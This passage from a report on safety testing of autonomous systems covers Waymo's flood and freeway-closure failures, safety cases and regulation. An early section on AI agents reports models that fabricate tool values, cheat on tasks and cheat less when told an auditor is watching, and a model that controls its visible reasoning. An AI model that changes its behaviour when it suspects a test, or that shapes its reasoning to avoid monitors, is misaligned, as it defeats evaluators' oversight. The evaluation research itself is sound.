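When a tool times out, the agent can at least see that something failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* covers two types of failure with such a signal and six without, and finds that agents state values their tools never returned. *AgentCheck* (2026), which injected 12 types of fault, one at a time, into tool results across 120 scenarios and five agents, also identifies silent faults in the data as a major concern. If each of four tools independently has a 5% chance of a fault, 19% of runs will contain at least one fault and only 1.4% will contain two or more, so testing one fault at a time covers most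 faulty runs, but a network outage can break all four tools at once.

Testers also have to check that an agent doesn't always trust its tools or always distrust them. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks in *ToolFailBench* (2026), the tool returns a correct value that differs from the one the model probably learned in training. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), tools return stale summaries or figures in the wrong unit without warning, and the agent has to catch the error by checking the source data. The two tests belong together because an agent that always accepts what its tools return would pass the first and fail the second.

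### When the model recognises the test

Driving software responds to its readings whether or not they come from a simulator, but a language model may notice that a situation looks artificial and behave differently. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

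Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests as tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its measured cheating rate is 0.4 × 20% = 8%, while its rate in real use could be 20%. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model assumes it is in an exercise and takes risks that it wouldn't take with real data.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting how often models voice suspicion doesn't reliably measure how often they recognise tests. In a separate part of their study, Ozer and Nti had graders look for signs of test awareness in 141 answers about hypothetical dilemmas. The human grader found none and the two model graders found between three and six, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the results. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its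 reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A better method is to change one detail and compare behaviour. In half the runs, Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3's cheating fell from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's hardly changed. These comparisons were exploratory, and they measure the effect of being watched rather than of recognising a test. To measure the effect of recognition in the same way, a tester could run each task once with an obviously artificial company name and round numbers, and once with details from real work.

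The conflict itself can also reveal to a model that it is being evaluated. A software test that expects 7 not to be a prime number looks planted, whereas conflicts in real projects are usually subtler. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by searching for reports of incorrect tests. Such cases take longer to find than altered tests take to generate, but they give a model less reason to suspect that it is being evaluated.

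## Deciding to deploy, and what operation then reveals

The operator of a driverless car eventually has to decide whether to let it carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By then the operator may have evidence from simulated failures, track tests, a proof about the planner and millions of supervised miles, each covering a different part of the problem. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

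### A safety case for heavy rain

A safety case begins with a claim, such as that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in heavy rain on streets with speed limits up to 40 mph. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones, explain why those are together enough to establish it, and support each with test results and other evidence. They also list the gaps they know about and the assumptions that the argument depends on but the evidence doesn't establish. The entries below are invented.

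| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects people and vehicles early enough | Closed-loop runs with simulated rain, track tests under sprinklers | Simulated rain hides as much from the lidar as real rain does | No tests of heavy rain at night |
| It leaves enough room to brake | Braking tests on a wet track | Wet roads have at least half the grip of dry ones | Oil or mud on the road |
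| It stays out of deep water | Drills in which staff close flood-prone streets after a weather alert | The alert arrives before the water does | Burst water mains |
| It stops safely if a sensor fails | Fault injection during simulated rain | A safe place to stop is within reach | Several cars needing the same place |

The operator can accept a gap, close it with more tests, or avoid the conditions involved, for instance by not driving the car in heavy rain after dark. The list of claims can also be incomplete. The table has no claim about a storm that cuts the power to the traffic lights, and more evidence for its four claims wouldn't reveal the omission.

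One false assumption can invalidate a safety case even when every test result in it is correct. Suppose the fleet's routes would lead its cars to deep water 200 times a year if nobody closed any streets. The safety case assumes that alerts arrive in time in 99% of cases, which leaves two encounters a year. If they actually arrive in time in only 70% of cases, there are 60 encounters a year, 30 times as many.

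A second barrier is the car's ability to recognise deep water and stop. If this works nine times out of ten, the 60 encounters lead to six cars in the water. But that calculation assumes the two barriers fail independently, and a sudden cloudburst could flood a street before any alert while also making the water harder to detect.

### UL 4600 and ISO 34502

UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products. Philip Koopman, whose criticisms of Waymo appear earlier in this report, was a main contributor. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that a safety case must address, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test.

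Under UL 4600, work on unknown conditions continues after launch, because the developer must keep looking for signs that the safety case is wrong. The main tool is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. In the rain example, the indicator could be the share of deep-water encounters that come before the alert, with a threshold of 1%. If the assumption were right, there would be only a 10% chance that any of the first ten encounters came before the alert, so a single one would be reason to investigate.

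The choice of indicator matters because one that works for some dangers can miss others. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, tested simple indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This indicator is useful for rear-end collisions, but it would rate a car that enters an empty, closed lane as safe because the car has plenty of room ahead.

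ISO 34502 (2022) is a framework for testing automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It derives scenarios from the ways perception, traffic and vehicle control can go wrong, and focuses on reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane-keeping contains a similar phrase. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that a developer must show which collisions count as foreseeable before showing that the car avoids them, and that statistics about the operational design domain can help.

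Those statistics depend on whose driving is counted. If a deeply flooded fast road turns up on average once in 5 million miles, someone who drives 600,000 miles in a lifetime has about an 11% chance of ever meeting one, while a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets one about every nine days. The fleet's operator therefore deals routinely with a hazard that an individual driver could reasonably never think about.

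### The United Nations regulation

Governments adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the rules went through two votes because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement that lets manufacturers sell a car in all member countries once one of them has approved it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the US, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

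As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 isn't yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object, which seems unlikely because everyone who voted in June was in favour. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law. The law firm Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy it (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

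The January draft that Sidley describes requires a manufacturer to define the operational design domain, identify hazards and submit a safety case showing that no unreasonable risk remains, but it sets no numerical safety threshold. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators audit whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After launch, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, report safety-relevant events and use them to revise its list of hazards. Conditions that nobody foresaw are therefore mostly left to monitoring after the cars are on the road.

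In its comments to the US regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, objected that the draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are "sufficient" or how to quantify foreseeability. It said this creates "an infinite test space". The complaint is fair, and the engineers Song and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty. But developers could easily meet a fixed number by testing many slight variations of one scenario.

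The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology", and work on them continues. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK suggested possible requirements for how a car performs when expected remote support doesn't come, as happened in San Francisco's blackout.

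### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

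The car had detected the water, so the main failure was in the decision. It may also have misjudged the depth, which Waymo's account does not rule out. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water "on higher speed roadways", which suggests that its cars were more likely to stop on slower roads. The likely reason is that stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous and most water on a wet road is harmless. Both the difference between roads and the reason for it are inferences.

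If so, the engineers could probably have found the problem with a simple test. They could have given the planner an input indicating impassable water ahead, and repeated the run with speed limits of 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 mph. They wouldn't have needed to simulate a realistic flood, because perception hadn't failed. The oracle would have to fail any run in which the car entered the water, even if the car slowed down first.

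On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooded fast roads. This first fix did not change how a car decides what to do when it reaches water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

Two weeks later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck during a storm in Atlanta despite these precautions. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect. The assumption in the third row of the rain safety case was false in this storm.

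A robotaxi carrying a journalist in the same storm made three mistakes, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It first tried to pull over for safety, but this fallback led it into a flooded church car park, where it got stuck. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water and got stuck again, while other cars got through more easily in the next lane.

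The vehicle drove in at normal speed, which suggests that the software didn't recognise the water that time, or didn't recognise it as deep. If so, a planner that always stopped for detected floods would have prevented the San Antonio loss but not this one. Finding a perception failure would have required recordings of real standing water, such as those from the flooded test track proposed earlier.

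Testing the weather precautions is easier. The operator can use records of past storms to compare the times of the alerts with the first reports of flooded streets, and count how often the flooding came first. It can also simulate the fleet with the alert delayed by 10, 30 or 60 minutes, or with no alert at all. A burst water main could flood streets without a weather alert, and Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to one. Engadget reported that the company paused its San Francisco service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

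### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's engineering directors, had already pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. These were known hazards in the terms of ISO 21448, and both caused trouble within a year.

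| Date in 2026 | Place | What the cars did | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, six times | Did not recognise the signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure | None in the state's announcement |

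The first two rows come from the 2 July version of Waymo's recall filing to NHTSA, which covers 3,871 vehicles. The last row comes from the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) and other news reports.

The April events were failures to perceive. A test of contradictory information, such as a closure sign on a ramp that the map shows as open, might have exposed them. For the May events, the filing doesn't distinguish failures of perception from failures of decision. If the cars recognised the cones but gave priority to avoiding something else, they could have passed a test with cones alone. The test would also have needed a second hazard, such as slow traffic in the open lane, so that avoiding it conflicted with staying out of the closed lane. A falsification search could vary the gap between the cones and the position of the other vehicles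 until the car drove through the cones. All this is inference from a few lines of the filing.

The failure also seems to have been easy to reproduce. Five cars made the mistake on one day in April and seven on one day in May. If several of them were at the same closure, testing on an accurate copy of it would probably have revealed the error within a few runs. We would also need to know how many Waymos went past correctly, which the filing doesn't include.

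Clusters like these are also a reason to test the fleet as a whole. The tester sends one simulated car into a closure, then counts how many more follow before the operator's systems or staff block the road. Testing this way could prevent later incursions in a cluster, such as the sixth and seventh, though not the first.

Waymo's fixes failed twice. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. After the events of 18 May, it restricted freeway driving again and released a software update intended to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it detects it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the update by 29 June. The update plainly allowed for some further mistakes, because slowing down inside a construction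 zone helps only a car that has already entered it.

After the incursion on 5 November and the attempt to pass a police traffic break the next day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November. The June update had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo says this applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it may not have helped at a traffic break elsewhere. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

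The state's announcement shows that the fix was inadequate but does not explain why. The cars could have missed the closure, or recognised it and still driven in. Engineers can distinguish between these failures with the simulator method described earlier for the traffic break.

### From a field event to a regression test

A regression test is one that engineers repeat on every new version of the software to check that an old failure hasn't come back. To make one from an incursion into closed lanes, they would typically:

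1. Save the sensor recordings, the map, the software version and any messages from remote staff.
2. Rebuild the event as a closed-loop scenario.
3. Run the old software in it several times. If the old version doesn't fail, the scenario is missing whatever caused the failure.
4. Run the corrected software, with an oracle that states where the car may and may not go.
5. Add the scenario to the set that every later release has to pass.

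The last step guards against updates like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

Passing the replay shows only that the car can handle one set of details. Suppose a closure has four details that matter (the gap between cones, the lighting, the speed of nearby traffic and the position of the works vehicles) and each has five possible values. That makes 625 versions of the scene, and the replay tests only one. A fix that works in 500 versions, including the replayed one, passes the replay but still fails in a fifth of them.

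Engineers can reduce this risk by developing the fix on 400 of the versions and keeping the other 225 for a final test. They also need scenes in which the correct response is to keep driving, such as a row of cones beside an open lane. Even then, all 625 scenes have cones, so none shows a closure marked only by a single parked lorry.

A repeat failure on the road is also easy to misread, because it can happen even after an update that greatly reduces the failure rate. Suppose, using invented rates, that the fleet meets 20 freeway closures a week and enters one in 50, and that an update cuts this to one in 500. Over the 19 weeks between 25 June and 5 November, the fleet would meet 380 closures and have a 53% chance of entering at least one. So the November incursion doesn't prove that the June update achieved nothing. The update may have made the cars much better, but still not good enough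 to drive among road workers.

### Who bears the risk of discovery

Waymo's case for operating while it learns rests on its low rate of injury crashes and how fast it can correct a mistake. It restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, and it updated 3,871 vehicles in two weeks in June. Nobody can correct human drivers that quickly. Delay would also mean more injury crashes if human drivers made the same trips instead. At the rates given earlier, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars do. If half the robotaxi miles are empty and the trips replace private cars, the number of crashes avoided per million robotaxi miles falls to about 1.2.

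But those rates come from city streets, so they aren't evidence that the cars are safe on freeways. Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and said that the ones on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Sixteen entries into closed lanes and construction zones without an injury are weak evidence that the next one will cause no injury. By the rule of three, they support only the claim that fewer than about one in five such entries would hurt somebody, and even that assumes the entries were independent.

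Critics object that the public bears the risk while the company finds its mistakes. A road worker behind a row of cones, for example, hasn't agreed to take part in a test and doesn't benefit from the ride. According to Baron, California state senator Dave Cortese said before the freeway launch that Waymo was taking "a tremendous risk" by growing so fast with so little local control. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, argues in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that driverless cars should meet a higher standard before widespread use.

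The disagreement becomes sharper as a fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added more cars. A passenger comparing a robotaxi with a human driver should look at the crash rate, but a city has to plan for the ambulances and blocked streets that result from the total number of crashes.

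Learning on public roads is easiest to defend when no reasonable test would have found the problem first. The decision to drive into detected floodwater doesn't seem to meet that standard. Nor do the problems with lane closures, since Waymo knew before launch that freeway construction would be different. The second failed fix further strengthens the case for California's order. The order is also fairly narrow, since it lets the service continue on city streets, where Waymo's safety evidence is good.

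The restriction stays until Waymo shows that its corrections work. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo says it will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over when the software makes a mistake. At a hypothetical 20 closures a week, the cars would take almost three years to encounter the 3,000 closures needed to show, with 95% confidence, that they would enter fewer than one in 1,000. Staged closures on a test track could shorten that considerably if they are varied enough to resemble the real ones.
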